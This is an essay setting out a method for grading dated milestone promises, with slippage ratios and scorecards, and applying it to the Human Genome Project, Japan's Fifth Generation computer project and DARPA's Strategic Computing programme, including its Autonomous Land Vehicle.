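# Milestone forecasts of publicly funded brain and AI programmes, and how they turned out

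## What a milestone forecast is and how to score one

A milestone forecast is a public statement that a named result will exist by a named date. Scientists who run large government-funded research programmes often make these forecasts at the government's request. In brain research and artificial intelligence, the practice goes back at least to Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, which began in 1982, and continues in current programmes such as the United States' Genesis Mission. Some of the promised results arrived on time, while others came late, from a different laboratory, or not at all. Comparing the forecasts fairly requires a fixed method, because a programme's supporters and critics can usually each find a version of the promise that suits them.

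The Human Genome Project is a good case for learning the method, although it concerned neither brains nor computers. This international effort began in 1990 and aimed to read the order of the roughly 3 billion chemical letters (bases) in human DNA. Its leaders published target dates, revised them publicly and declared success early, in 2003. In 2022 another group published the part that the project had left unread.

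### Why research goals come with dates

Budgets are one reason programmes forecast dates. In 1989 a committee of the US House of Representatives asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for a spending plan in time for its next hearings. NIH and its partner, the Department of Energy (DOE), responded with *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), which requested about $200 million a year for about 15 years for the Human Genome Project, or about $3 billion in total. The agencies could not have given that total without estimating how long the project would take. The project's rivals for public money had dates too. *The Human Genome Project*, an April 2003 essay by Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, set it beside the Space Station Freedom ($30 billion, due 1999) and the Superconducting Super Collider ($11 billion, due 1999).

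Dates also help managers. The three essayists had run the project for its main funders, and they credited much of its success to goals with timetables and intermediate steps, but said deadlines are "worthless if no one tracks whether they are being met". Their staff counted each sequencing centre's output weekly and were prepared to move work from a slow centre to a faster one.

Programmes can also set a date in response to competition. In May 1998 a private company, Celera Genomics, set out to sequence the human genome, and the public project's leaders feared that people might have to pay a subscription for access. In February 1999, when less than 15% of the genome had been sequenced, Francis Collins, who led the NIH side, proposed bringing the rough draft forward by 18 months, to spring 2000. Centres that tried to more than double or triple their output in a year had nearly always failed,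 and this plan needed a tenfold rise within months. The draft came out on 26 June 2000.

### Forecasts, targets and sales pitches

Collins's date for the draft was a target, a result that a programme commits to aim for whether or not it expects to reach it. A forecast is a statement of what someone believes will happen. A few months earlier, when the National Human Genome Research Institute announced that it now meant to finish the whole sequence by the end of 2003, two years early (NHGRI, 1998), Collins had said candidly that the project "has never settled for making safe projections". People who set such ambitious targets should expect to miss a fair share of them, and those misses do not show bad judgement, as they would if the same dates had been offered as forecasts.

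A sales pitch is a statement that serves to win money or support. In a mild example from the 1990 plan, NIH and DOE wrote that the work would help to understand and eventually treat many of more than 4,000 genetic diseases. They did not say how many or by when, so no outcome could prove them wrong. One sentence can be a forecast, a target and a pitch at once, and the record seldom shows the motive. It is therefore more practical to grade every dated statement by the same rules and note beside the grade whether it was worded as a prediction, an aim or a conditional promise.

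### Three levels of promise

Programmes tend to make the same promise in several places, and it changes from one to the next. The grant or contract text binds the recipients. The published plan informs scientists and funders of what should happen. Speeches and press releases repeat the promise to everyone else, usually without its conditions.

The genome project's closest equivalent to a contract is the memorandum that NIH and DOE signed in 1988, which lists the complete sequence of a reference genome as a goal but gives no date. In their 1990 plan, the agencies expected the programme to take "at least fifteen years". Sequencing then cost $2 to $5 a base, and they would not consider sequencing even one whole chromosome until the price fell below 50 cents. In the 1993 revision, *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project*, Collins and Galas gave the year 2005, but wrote that meeting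 it would require $100 million a year for sequencing technology alone, starting immediately. According to NHGRI's 2003 press release announcing the project's completion, *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project*, Congress had been told at the outset simply to expect completion by the end of 2005.

The grade depends on which of these versions is scored. The memorandum cannot be scored, while the version Congress heard sets a clear deadline. The 1990 wording, "at least fifteen years", sets only a minimum, so a project that took thirty years would meet the forecast and one that finished in twelve would not. Critics who quote the press release and defenders who quote the plan may both be quoting accurately, so each score should state which level of statement it grades.

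### The scoring procedure

1. Quote the claim word for word, with its conditions. Paraphrase is where the 50-cent clause disappears.
2. Fix the source and the date: who made the claim, in which document, on what day, and at which of the three levels.
3. Fix the threshold, the measurable level at which the milestone counts as reached. Take it from the promise itself. If the words allow a strict and a lenient reading, score both.
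4. Find the due date. A vague date runs to its last day, so "1995" means 31 December, and a US fiscal year ends on 30 September.
5. Find evidence of the result from someone other than the person who made the promise, or at least a measurement that others could check.
6. Assign one of the six outcome grades below.
7. Compute the slippage ratio.

| Outcome grade | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Met on time | The programme reached the threshold by the due date |
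| Met late | The programme reached it after the due date |
| Met by others | The result appeared, but from a different group or by a different method than the programme planned |
| Missed | The date has passed and nobody has reached the threshold |
| Replaced | The programme dropped the goal and exchanged it for another before the date came due |
| Unscorable | The claim lacks a date or a usable threshold, or no evidence survives |

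The slippage ratio is the time a milestone actually took divided by the time forecast for it. The clock starts when the work starts or, for a forecast made along the way, on the day of the forecast. A ratio of 1 means the work finished on time, and 2 means it took twice as long as forecast. If nobody has reached the milestone yet, the time elapsed so far gives a minimum ratio, which grows every year. The ratio makes a five-year forecast comparable with a fifteen-year one, but it penalises delays on short forecasts more heavily. A one-year delay gives a ratio of 2.0 on a one-year forecast and 1.07 on a fifteen-year one.

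### The Human Genome Project, scored

The claim to score is the 1990 goal of a "complete sequence of human DNA". NIH and DOE put the fifteen-year plan into effect on 1 October 1990, so it ran until 30 September 2005. Collins and Galas used the same schedule, counting September 1998 as the end of the eighth year. Congress's date, "end of 2005", is three months later and changes the ratios only slightly.

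On 14 April 2003 the consortium of sequencing centres declared the project complete, 12.5 years after the start, for a slippage ratio of 0.84. NHGRI put the finish "two and a half years ahead of time", which fits the September date. The threshold for completion was 95% of the gene-containing part of the genome, sequenced to 99.99% accuracy. The achieved figure was 98% in the table that Collins and colleagues published that month, and 99% in the DOE's copy, which the Human Genome Project Information Archive preserves. Both figures exceed the threshold, so on this reading the grade is "met on time".

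The gene-containing part is not the whole genome, however. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*, a fact sheet last updated in June 2024, puts the 2003 sequence at 92% of the genome, with fewer than 400 gaps. A rough check supports this figure. In *Beyond the Human Genome Project*, Taylor, Eizenga and colleagues (2024) count 2.85 billion bases in the finished sequence, which is 93% of the roughly 3.055 billion in the complete genome. So 99% and 92% are both correct for the 2003 sequence, the first as a share of the gene-containing part and the second as a share of the whole genome.

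It is easy to lose track of which denominator a percentage uses. In 2003 NHGRI wrote that the draft of June 2000 covered 90% of the gene-containing part of the human genome, but in the fact sheet the same draft covers 90% of the whole genome. If 99% of the gene-containing part equals 92% of the genome, then 90% of the gene-containing part is only about 84% of the genome, so the two statements cannot both be exact.

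The DNA still unsequenced in 2003 was mostly repetitive. Sequencing machines read chromosomes in fragments, and software joins the fragments where their ends overlap. Taylor and colleagues compare this to a jigsaw puzzle in which the repeats are the blue sky, because a piece fits equally well in many places. Longer fragments solved the problem. Nurk, Koren and colleagues (2022), in *The complete sequence of a human genome*, combined very accurate reads of about 20,000 bases with less accurate ones of more than 100,000. They also chose a cell line whose two copies of each chromosome are nearly identical, so that differences between the copies would not cause assembly errors. They published on 31 March 2022, 31.5 years after the project began. The slippage ratio against the strict threshold is therefore 2.1, and the result was 16.5 years late.

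"Met by others" is a slightly better grade for the 2022 result than "met late". Some of the 2022 team worked at NHGRI, but the group was a new consortium that Adam Phillippy and Karen Miga founded in 2019. The original project had closed in 2003, leaving the last gaps to "individual research projects and new technologies". The new method matters little to the grade, since NIH and DOE had written in 1990 that the eventual technology might still be at the design stage.

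A threshold can be set even higher. The 2022 sequence had no Y chromosome, and in three of the five arrays of ribosomal genes (which code for parts of the cell's protein factories), the team had to put the copies in an artificial order. The consortium added a complete Y chromosome from a different donor about a year later.

There is a fair case that the lenient threshold was not a dodge. The managers agreed on quality goals for finished chromosomes before the first one came out, in 1999, so they did not invent the standard on the day of the announcement. The omitted sequence also contained little of what most geneticists were after. Of the 19,969 protein-coding genes that Nurk and colleagues predict, only 99 lie in the newly added sequence. The press noticed the gap too. The Scientist reported in April 2003 that the genome was "not completely complete, and perhaps never will be", a pessimistic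 forecast that lasted nineteen years. However, the 1990 plan used the word "complete", and NHGRI later described the aim as "all of the DNA", so the scorecard should include both readings.

The 1990 plan also set smaller milestones. A genetic map, which orders landmarks by how often parents pass them on together, was due by September 1995. It arrived a year early and in finer detail than planned. A physical map, with a marker every 100,000 bases, was due at the same time. In 1993 Collins and Galas kept the spacing but moved the date to 1998, in an article that described the project as on or ahead of schedule. By October 1998 the project had 52,000 markers, more than the 30,000 needed for that spacing. Scored against the original date, the milestone was met up to three years late. The agencies had also promised to support about 600 trainees a year by the fifth year. Collins and Galas called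 that number "unattainable" and replaced it with a goal that had no number. NHGRI's 2003 announcement that the project had met or surpassed all its goals was true of the goals as revised.

| Source | Threshold | Due date | Outcome | Delay | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH–DOE memorandum, 1988 | Complete sequence of a reference genome | None | Unscorable | – | – |
| NIH and DOE, 1990 | 95% of the gene-containing part | 30 Sept 2005 | Met on time, April 2003 | 2.5 years early | 0.84 |
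| Same | Every chromosome except Y, without gaps | 30 Sept 2005 | Met by others, March 2022 | 16.5 years | 2.1 |
| NHGRI (1998) | 95% of the gene-containing part | 31 Dec 2003 | Met on time, April 2003 | 8 months early | 0.87 |
| NIH and DOE, 1990 | Genetic map, 2 to 5 centimorgans between markers | 30 Sept 1995 | Met on time, Sept 1994 | 1 year early | 0.8 |
| Same | Physical map, one marker per 100,000 bases | 30 Sept 1995 | Met late, by Oct 1998 | Up to 3 years | Up to 1.6 |
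| Same | About 600 trainees a year | 30 Sept 1995 | Replaced, 1993 | – | – |

### Limits of the method

Eight programmes are a small reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to a present one to yield a success rate. Each programme contains many milestones, but these are not independent trials, because one budget cut or one good machine affects them all.

Fame also skews the choice of programmes, because people remember the spectacular failures and successes and forget those in between. A fairer sample would start from a list drawn up before the results came in. The essay by Collins and colleagues has something close to that, a comparison of five publicly funded projects from about 1990, each with a price and a completion date. We would learn more about official dates by scoring all five than by scoring the genome project alone.

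Hindsight bias is harder to remove. Anyone who scores the genome project now knows that it succeeded if the target was the "gene-containing" sequence but was sixteen years late if the target was the "complete" sequence, and can be swayed by this when choosing a definition, without noticing. Scorers can reduce this bias by quoting the claim before looking up the result and by recording who set each threshold and when. Neither step helps much when the original promise was vague, because the scorer then has to supply the missing number.

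## Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, 1982–1993

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) ran the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project from April 1982 to March 1993 and spent about ¥54 billion on it. Earlier generations of computers were distinguished by their parts, from vacuum tubes through transistors to ever denser chips, but MITI's planners wanted the fifth to differ in what it did. The machines would draw conclusions from stored knowledge, and people would talk to them in everyday language. Even in the project's final year, people disagreed about what it had promised.

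MITI had previously helped Japanese computer makers catch up with foreign ones. Its planners now thought Japan could set the direction itself, and they accepted that this carried a high risk of failure.

### Logic programs and inferences per second

In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules instead of the usual list of steps, and the computer works out what follows. Given the facts that Aiko is Ken's parent and Ken is Mari's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, it can find Mari's grandparent without being told how to search. Each use of a rule is one logical inference, and engineers rated such machines in logical inferences per second (LIPS). One inference took an ordinary computer 100 to 1,000 instructions, according to JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981), and computers of the time reached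 10,000 to 100,000 LIPS. The magazine COMPUTE! (1983) put an Apple II home computer at about 100 LIPS.

The planners hoped to get most of the computers' speed from parallel processing, in which many processors share one job. Logic programs seemed to suit this because the conditions in a logical rule have no natural order, so several processors can check them at once.

### The targets of 1981

A committee under Tohru Moto-oka of the University of Tokyo chose the technology between 1979 and 1981, working through JIPDEC, a non-profit computing centre that MITI supported. It aimed for a machine that would run at 100 million to 1 billion LIPS, 1,000 to 100,000 times the speed of existing computers, and search a store of 100 to 1,000 gigabytes within several seconds. Most of the applications also had numerical targets, with lower ones for the middle of the project.

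| Application | Midway target | Final target |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | 5,000 words | 100,000 words, 90% accurate |
| Answering specialist questions | 2,000 words, 1,000 rules | 5,000 words, 10,000 rules |
| Typing from speech | Several hundred to several thousand words | About 10,000 words |
| Storing and finding pictures | 10,000 items | 100,000 items |
| Playing Go | About amateur 10 kyu, a casual player | Amateur 1 dan, a strong club player |

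Under the translation target, people would correct the remaining 10% of a translation, and the whole job would cost at most 30% of what human translators charged. The speech typewriter would analyse meaning and correct its own errors. The committee planned to finish prototypes in 1990.

The government started the work in 1982 on a ten-year schedule of three years for basic technology, four for subsystems and three for a complete prototype. Koichi Furukawa, one of the planners, later summarised the goal as a prototype with a thousand processors and a speed of 100 million to 1 billion LIPS, according to *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993). The three stages cost about ¥8 billion, ¥22 billion and ¥21 billion. MITI then added an eleventh year, at ¥3.6 billion, to evaluate and improve the system. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*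 (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the total as ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million.

### What existed in 1992 and 1993

The Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), a new body in Tokyo, carried out the research with staff borrowed mostly from computer companies. In October 1989 the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported criticism that the machine on show had only 64 processors, when the Japanese had first spoken of 1,000. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who headed the project, called the progress "very satisfactory". Ross Overbeek of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States thought that the Japanese had pioneered some aspects of the technology.

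By June 1992, when ICOT showed its results at an international conference in Tokyo, it had five models of the Parallel Inference Machine (PIM). The models had about 1,000 processors "in total", according to the conference handout *Achievements of the FGCS Project*. The largest, PIM/p, had at most 512, grouped in clusters of eight that shared a memory, according to *Outline of 5 modules of PIM*. The processors had special instructions for handling logic programs.

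At the conference, ICOT's engineers credited a full-size PIM/p with about 250 million reductions per second (a reduction is the equivalent of an inference in ICOT's own language). That figure comes from another handout, *What is PIM?*, and refers to append, a very simple test that joins two lists. The official evaluation, *第五世代コンピュータ・プロジェクト 最終評価報告書* (電子計算機基礎技術開発推進委員会, March 1993), gives a peak of 156 million LIPS for PIM/p, and 153 million for PIM/m, a model with 256 processors. These are the figures to score because they are later and lower. The review committee called the speed the highest in the world and about 100 times that of a large general-purpose computer.

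The machines ran KL1, ICOT's parallel logic language, under an operating system called PIMOS. The first version of PIMOS had about 44,000 lines of KL1, and the team finished it about half a year after the experimental hardware was ready. ICOT also built around twenty trial applications. One was a theorem prover that ran more than 200 times faster on 256 processors than on one, and it settled part of an open problem in group theory, a branch of algebra. A simulator for chip designs ran 166 times faster on 256 processors and took about three person-months to write. The review committee thought that conventional parallel programming would have needed at least ten times the effort. A legal program combined statutes with past judgments to suggest how the law might apply to a new case, and another program compared protein sequences. Neither had been in the original plan.

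Bibel's *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992) also reported near-linear speed-ups in several cases, meaning that doubling the number of processors almost doubled the speed. This was an achievement because parallel machines of the time mostly handled regular numerical work, while logic programs divide into uneven pieces that are hard to share out.

The project did not deliver most of the applications that had attracted public attention in 1981. ICOT never built the speech and picture interface. The review committee explained that interpreting speech and pictures had turned out to require enormous background knowledge, so from the middle stage the researchers concentrated on natural language and knowledge representation. The project produced tools for research on Japanese, but no translation system at the promised scale. It also produced a Go player, *Go-sedai*, but the committee did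 not report its playing strength. ICOT's planners had also wanted a separate machine for storing knowledge. The committee counted that goal as met because the PIM had a file system, and did not mention the 100-gigabyte target.

### The dispute over the goals

A New York Times story of 5 June 1992, reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, said that the project was ending without having met many of its ambitious goals. Fuchi told the newspaper that people had called the project too reckless ten years earlier, and that critics now complained "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals". He may have been partly reporting the critics' view, but he did not dispute that the project had fallen short of those goals.

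In an evaluation dated the day before that story appeared, Bibel, a German specialist in automated reasoning, called the project "an outstanding success". Bibel argued that the public had mistaken a vision of knowledge engineering for the project's final targets. Bibel judged the economic impact to be "probably close to zero", which would make the project a total failure by that measure, but argued that basic research should not be judged this way because its effects take many years to appear.

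The 1981 report only partly supports Bibel. It was a preliminary study, not a contract, and most of its numbers are worded as aims. Furukawa's later summary of the project's goals gives numbers only for the processors and the speed. But JIPDEC itself had listed the translating machine and the speech typewriter under "targets and specifications", with the vocabulary each should handle, so the public did not invent them. The 1993 review committee also counted speech and picture processing among the project's original themes.

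The promise of machine intelligence grew as people repeated it. The 1981 report predicted that the new machines' intelligence would "approach that of a human being", while a 1982 text by Moto-oka, quoted in Gaines's *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, said it would "match that of a human being". Much of the press then confused the project with another MITI programme, which aimed to build a very fast numerical supercomputer. By the mid-1980s, Gaines was asking whether the fifth generation was being oversold.

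In a report on a 1982 visit, the Israeli computer scientist Ehud Shapiro recorded that the project aimed to build complete systems, both hardware and software, suited to the main uses of computers in the 1990s, and to raise Japan's standing in the world through original research. Shapiro (1992) judged that it had fully achieved both goals. But Shapiro had also hoped that ten years of work would prove the superiority of logic programming beyond doubt and bring commercial applications close, and wrote that neither had happened. The judgement that the project met its first goal is hard to accept, because a system suited to the main uses of computers in the 1990s should have had at least some commercial users.

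### How independent were the judges?

Shapiro described the workshop as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present. Members of what he called the "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another, praised the project and urged the officials to keep ICOT open. As far as he knew, they had not agreed on this beforehand, and he added that such uniform opinions may have been sensible after all. A simpler explanation for their agreement is that they all worked in the field ICOT was funding.

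Shapiro had a stake as well, having invented Concurrent Prolog, one of the languages that ICOT's researchers studied before designing their own. Bibel openly described his contact with the project's leaders, which went back to 1979, and the vision of logic he shared with Fuchi. He and Gilles Kahn of the French institute INRIA both gave invited lectures at the launch conference in October 1981, according to the printed programme (JIPDEC 1982). The 1993 committee quoted Kahn praising the project's effect on international research. It had also advised MITI on the project's future, and in 1992 it recommended the follow-on programme that the ministry then paid for.

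The praise should therefore count for less than the criticisms these people made against their own interest. Most speakers at the workshop thought that ICOT's hardware had little long-term significance, and some called the heavy spending on it a mistake. Everyone seemed to agree that the project had reduced its influence by writing software that ran only on its own machines. Yuji Yamadori, a director at JIPDEC, wrote in 1993 that the project had reached its objectives "to a certain extent". The newspaper's account was also slanted, because it presented the decision to give the software away as a sign of defeat. Shapiro pointed out that ICOT had planned from the beginning to share its results with other countries.

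By all accounts, the project's clearest success was training people. The New York Times wrote that it had trained hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers, and Bibel that it had trained hundreds of young researchers.

### Why the project missed

One cause was the decision to build special hardware, which the engineers carried out well. They calculated that 250 million reductions per second corresponded to about 3.6 billion instructions per second, or about 14 instructions per reduction. The planners had initially assumed 100 to 1,000. But a single PIM processor was not fast. Dividing the measured peaks by the number of processors gives about 0.3 million LIPS for PIM/p and 0.6 million for PIM/m. The official comparison, which put the system at 100 times the speed of a large general-purpose computer, implies about 1.5 million LIPS for that computer, making it as fast as two to five PIM processors.

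General-purpose computers had also improved during the project, and at 1.5 million LIPS they ran logic programs 15 to 150 times faster than the machines of 1981. Their makers could spread the cost of each new chip over a large market, while ICOT had to design its processors for a few machines. Furukawa found that the speed of one of ICOT's sequential processors quadrupled every three years. At that rate, a three-year-old design has a quarter of the speed of a new one, so a small team has to redesign constantly to keep up. The computer industry had meanwhile settled on standard chips and the Unix operating system.

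ICOT's software was hard to move to ordinary computers. As Kahaner relays, anyone who wanted to run the larger KL1 programs needed one of ICOT's own machines. The version for Unix computers was good enough for learning the language but not for serious use. MITI therefore paid for two more years of work, from April 1993, to port the software. By December 1994 ICOT had a Unix version called KLIC, and Kumon and Hatazawa (1994) were comparing its speed with that of ICOT's own machines.

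The choice of logic programming also caused problems. ICOT began with Prolog, the best-known logic language, but Prolog was not designed for parallel work. When it has several rules to choose from, it tries one and goes back to try the next if that fails. Furukawa called the lack of concurrency a serious problem, and ICOT's researchers turned to "committed choice" languages, in which the computer tests a condition attached to each rule, picks one rule that passes and never goes back. One of these, Kazunori Ueda's GHC, became the core of KL1. It made parallel programs much easier to write, but it lacked the automatic search that had made logic programming attractive for AI, so programmers had to write the search themselves when they needed it.

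Even a perfect programming language would not have supplied the knowledge the systems needed. The planners treated intelligence as fast inference over a large body of stored rules, and assumed that people could write those rules down. The review committee found that writing them was harder in law and the humanities than in the natural sciences. It also recalled that Japanese companies had invested heavily in machine translation in the early 1980s, expecting practical systems soon, and had learned that such systems worked only in narrow fields. The project could therefore meet its speed target without getting much closer to its translation target.

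Supporters instead blamed a shortage of time. In *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, Haridi and Sundström judged the goals ambitious but achievable, given what was known in the early 1990s. They blamed some compromises on the fixed ten-year term and the use of staff on loan, because a project with those limits cannot get the most out of both science and industry. Shapiro added that the applications came late and were written by people who did not need them. These problems may well explain why there were no commercial products in 1992, but not why logic programming remained a specialist tool afterwards, or why the translation systems that eventually worked well learned from large collections of translated text instead of using hand-written rules.

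The planners were right about parallel computing. The review committee recalled that it had looked like a dream in 1982, but by 1993 companies were bringing parallel machines to market, and nearly every computer now has several processors. ICOT built some of the earliest practical software for large parallel machines, although its own hardware did not lead to the commercial ones.

### The programmes launched in reply

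Fear of the Japanese plan helped other governments and companies find money for computing research, and the US Defense Department began its own programme partly in response. Bibel called three other efforts direct consequences of the project: MCC, a research consortium of American companies in Austin, Texas; ESPRIT, the European Community's information technology programme; and Alvey in Britain. *Policy-making in information technology* (Keliher, 1987) describes Alvey as a five-year, £350 million programme due to end in June 1988. When the British government announced it in April 1983, the minister spoke of industry's "mounting concern" about overseas competition (Hansard, 1983). Companies and universities worked together on knowledge-based systems, software engineering and chips, with money from two ministries and a research council (Hansard, 1988). One of those ministries and the research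 council commissioned the official evaluation, *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (Guy, 1991). Brian Oakley, who directed Alvey from 1983 to 1987, thought that it had improved cooperation between companies and universities and trained many skilled people, but that its overall impact was less than it could have been. He concluded in *Look Back in Alvey* that government support for research is not enough by itself to build a high-technology industry.

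### Scorecard

JIPDEC's 1981 report set a due date of 1990, but the ten-year schedule that the government adopted ran from April 1982 to 31 March 1992, the last day of Japan's fiscal year. This section counts time from April 1982. It compares the speed target with both due dates and the other targets with only the later one, which favours the project. Machines may have reached 100 million LIPS some months before the review committee reported it, so the delays given for speed are upper limits.

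Whether the project met its target for the number of processors depends on whether they all had to be in one machine. Furukawa described a single prototype with a thousand processors, and ICOT reached that number only by adding up the processors in five machines. For these hardware targets, "missed" means not met when the project closed, because nobody continued with the design.

The dates for the Go and speech targets come from outside the project. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best professionals, in March 2016, so a computer had certainly passed amateur 1 dan by then, and probably some years earlier. Shops were selling dictation software with vocabularies of more than 10,000 words by the late 1990s, but it did not analyse meaning, which the typewriter planned in 1981 was supposed to do. Current systems also meet the translation target, but JIPDEC did not explain whether "90%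 accurate" referred to words, sentences or documents, so no one can say when systems first met it.

The report also contains a forecast, worded as a prediction rather than an aim, that fifth generation computers would be "in wide use" in the 1990s.

| Source | Threshold | Due date | Outcome | Delay | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JIPDEC | 100 million LIPS, bottom of the range | 31 Dec 1990 | Met late, by March 1993 | Up to 2.2 years | Up to 1.3 |
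| Kahaner | Same | 31 March 1992 | Met late, by March 1993 | Up to 1 year | Up to 1.1 |
| Same | 1 billion LIPS, top of the range | 31 March 1992 | Missed; 156 million reached | – | – |
| Same | 1,000 processors in one machine | 31 March 1992 | Missed; 512 reached | – | – |
| Same | 1,000 processors in all | 31 March 1992 | Met late, by March 1993 | Up to 1 year | Up to 1.1 |
| JIPDEC | Translation, 100,000 words, 90% accurate | 31 March 1992 | Replaced; others met it later | Unknown | – |
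| Same | Typing from speech, 10,000 words | 31 March 1992 | Replaced; others met it by the late 1990s, on vocabulary alone | Up to 8 years | Up to 1.8 |
| Same | Go at amateur 1 dan | 31 March 1992 | Met by others, by March 2016 at the latest | Up to 24 years | Up to 3.4 |
| Same | Fifth generation computers in wide use | 31 Dec 1999 | Missed | – | – |
| Same | Intelligence approaching a human being's | 1990s | Unscorable; no threshold | – | – |

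## The US Strategic Computing program, 1983–1993

On 28 October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, issued a ten-year plan for what it called machine intelligence. Japan's Fifth Generation project had helped to prompt the plan, and both programmes were interested in parallel computers and in knowledge written down as rules. The American planners set dates for their goals much more readily. The plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), sets goals for vision, speech and language in nearly every second year up to 1993, and its charts link each goal to the work it depended on. The planners expected the first five years to cost about $600 million.

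Roland and Shiman (2002) estimate in *Strategic Computing* that about $1 billion in new money eventually went through the programme. DARPA commissioned their history, so they saw more of the agency's papers than most outsiders, but it later withdrew its support, so they had little reason to flatter it.

### Three applications to pull the research

An expert system is a program that imitates a specialist by applying rules the specialist has put into words, such as "if the road is blocked, look for another route". Engineers measured these programs by how many rules they had and how many the computer could "fire" (examine and act on) each second. According to DARPA, an average system in 1983 had 2,000 rules and fired 50 to 100 of them a second, and firing one rule could take tens of thousands of machine instructions.

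Expert systems appealed to the military because people could change the rules quickly. The planners described a radar that had failed in a recent conflict. Enemy aircraft approached in groups of four and then split in four directions, and the radar kept aiming at the middle of the group until it had lost them all. Programmers at home needed several days to write a correction and fly it out. The planners argued that an expert system would be easier to adapt to a new tactic.

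DARPA chose one application for each armed service. The army's was a self-driving vehicle, which needed computer vision. The air force's was the Pilot's Associate, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots that had to understand speech in a noisy cockpit. The navy's was a battle management system that would advise the commander of an aircraft carrier group and answer questions in ordinary English. All of them needed expert systems. The planners expected the applications to "pull" the research along. The vehicle, for example, would create demand for better vision programs, which would require faster computers, which would in turn require denser chips.

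DARPA started the applications and the research at about the same time, so the engineers building the vehicle had to begin with components they could already buy. When the laboratories produced a better component, the engineers had to fit it into a vehicle that was due to pass its next demonstration.

The planners wrote that the plan would change as the technology developed, and that they might replace the land vehicle with an underwater one. They labelled most of the dated goals "functional objectives", which makes them targets rather than forecasts, but they also wrote that they believed the programme's goals were achievable.

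### The dispute over dates

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, drafted the programme's first proposals in 1982. He wanted to fund what he called the technology base: chips, parallel computers, AI methods and the people to work on them. He was sure that military uses would follow, but he did not think anyone could predict which ones or when. He argued that asking researchers to name the applications in advance was like asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they would find, when they were making the trip to find out.

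Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, agreed with Kahn about the value of the research. But when he privately sounded out members of Congress, they told him that a request for $600 million or more would need a clear and hard-hitting proposal. Cooper therefore wanted specific products with target dates, and measurable steps along the way to show whether the work was on course.

In late summer 1983, while Kahn was in hospital for an operation, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a chip designer new to the agency, rewrite the plan around the applications. When Kahn returned, he agreed to supply the timelines on condition that the document named no author. He asked researchers around the country where their fields could be in five or ten years with enough money, and told them to be ambitious but realistic.

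Clint Kelly, who managed the vehicle project, polled the vision specialists, found their schedule far too cautious and, as he recalled, "sort of added twenty percent". They objected, and the vehicle's official dates were set by a compromise that he still considered too easy and they still considered too hard.

Kahn objected to setting dates for applications, but he accepted dated targets for computing speed. His draft of May 1983 had a signal-processing computer reaching a billion operations per second in 1986 and a trillion in 1990, and the final plan kept both figures. Researchers can reach a given speed by any of several designs, and if one fails they can switch to another. A self-driving vehicle needs good vision, planning and fast computers together, so a delay in any of them delays the vehicle. The results support Kahn on this point, because the programme met more of its goals for components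 than for complete machines.

Cooper could answer that there would have been no programme without the applications. President Reagan signed the funding into law on 8 December 1983, six weeks after the date on the plan. But Roland and Shiman also report that in April, before the dated plan existed, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, alarmed about Japan, urged Cooper to spend substantially more than the $50 million he was requesting for the first year. Congress might well have funded a vaguer plan, at least at first.

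### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) gives the schedule for the vehicle. On roads, it was to drive at up to 10 km/h in 1985 and 80 km/h by 1990. Off road, it was to reach 5 km/h in 1987 and 10 km/h by 1989.

The aerospace company Martin Marietta won the main contract in August 1984 and built a windowless box about three metres high on eight wheels. A colour video camera filmed the road, and software sorted the picture into road and not-road by colour. In its first public demonstration, in May 1985, the vehicle covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, or about 3.5 km/h. DARPA claimed that this was 100 times faster than any autonomous vehicle had driven before, but a Japanese laboratory had built a vehicle in 1977 that followed roads at up to 30 km/h, using special hardware to track white lines. Later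 in 1985, engineers added a laser scanner to the Martin Marietta vehicle to measure the distance to whatever lay ahead, with a range of 20 metres.

Accounts differ on whether the vehicle met the 10 km/h goal on time. The National Research Council gives an average of 3 km/h over one kilometre in 1985, and 10 km/h over four kilometres in 1986. Roland and Shiman write that the November 1985 demonstration required 10 km/h on a straight stretch and that the vehicle passed. The Council's 1985 figure matches the May run, so the Council may have left out the November one. But Roland and Shiman give only the speed DARPA required in November, not a measured speed.

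By 1987 the vehicle had a top speed of 20 km/h on the road. In that November's demonstration it averaged 14 km/h, and it steered around plastic rubbish bins at up to 8 km/h. This met all the requirements for that year's demonstration, but the 1990 goal required the vehicle to go four times as fast within three years.

Road following proved harder than anyone in the project expected. The software could usually distinguish the tarmac from the dirt beside it, but it made mistakes when other vehicles had tracked dirt onto the road. Shadows, repair patches and the glitter of low autumn sun on pebbles in the surface also caused errors. No single program worked everywhere. One that treated the ground as flat ran quickly but failed on hills, and another could handle hills but not curves.

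The first cross-country run was in August 1987, and trials continued for about a year. The vehicle drove at 3.5 to 5 km/h over several kilometres of slopes, gullies and scrub, and completed about 75% of its runs. This met the 5 km/h goal, but only on routes the team had chosen to have no obstacles smaller than the vehicle could reliably detect, which was 60 to 90 centimetres high. The National Research Council warns that such speeds do not show how the vehicle would have done on unknown ground. It also records that a person in a pickup truck drove the course at 10 km/h, so the 1989 goal amounted to matching a human driver.

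DARPA never tested that goal. On 6 November 1987, the day after the successful road demonstration, a panel of officials and researchers reviewed the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University complained that it was "too much demo-driven", and that Martin Marietta was looking for existing techniques instead of integrating the new ones from the laboratories. DARPA quietly abandoned the milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed for vision researchers, but few of them wanted to use it. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988.

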